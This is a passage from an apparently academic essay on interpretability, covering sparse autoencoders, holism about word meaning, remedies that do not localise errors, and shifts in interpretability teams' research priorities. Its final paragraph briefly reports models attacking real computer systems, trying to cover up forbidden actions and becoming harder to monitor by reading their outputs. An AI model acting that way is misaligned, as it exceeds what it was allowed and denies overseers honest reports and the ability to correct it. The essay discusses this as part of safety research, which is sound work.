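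For large trained networks, where nobody knows the right units, the objection is a reasonable hypothesis. But readable descriptions of the proposed units aren't enough, so an analyst has to test the units on new failures. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

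Philosophers of language have a similar dispute. Holists think a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view because they represent words by their positions relative to one another. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) considers whether sparse autoencoders undermine holism. If "king" is a combination of features such as masculine, royal and leader, its meaning may come from those features instead of from its relations to other words. Grindrod argues that holism still holds as long as the features are countable.

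Grindrod's paper includes a useful way to compare models, though it is about meaning, doesn't discuss errors, and so supports neither side directly. Grindrod and co-authors earlier argued that two models represent a word in the same way if the word has the same nearest neighbours in both, even if all its coordinates differ. The overlaps that cause interference can also match in two networks with completely different weights, which is why some attacks transfer between them. Relations between representations can therefore be more stable across networks than the properties of any component.

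### Too general to act on?

Another objection is that even if some errors have no responsible component, the alternative explanations aren't useful. "The network has too few dimensions" is true of almost every network, including on the inputs it gets right. It can also suggest a remedy that doesn't work. Stevinson and colleagues widened an image classifier's bottleneck and barely improved its accuracy under attack.

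That is a good reason to reject vague explanations, but some remedies that don't target a component have worked better than localisation. In Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, a penalty on margin changes prevented many new errors, while localisation prevented almost none. Chu and colleagues made a model's generated text repeatable by rechecking only its close decisions. Both remedies came from explanations specific enough to show what to measure.

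Research teams have also been moving towards explanations they can use soon. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced a change from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could solve directly, with experiments to measure its progress. Anthropic's team described a similar change in December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to focus on fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction.

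Lindsey's update gives mostly practical reasons for changing priorities. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor by reading their outputs. These reasons would justify the change even if every failure were caused by a faulty component, so the change isn't evidence that complete accounts are impossible. Anthropic's team still looks for the root causes of unwanted behaviour. This often depends on working out what the model was "thinking" or which features of the situation influenced its decision, and an investigator can do either without naming a faulty component.
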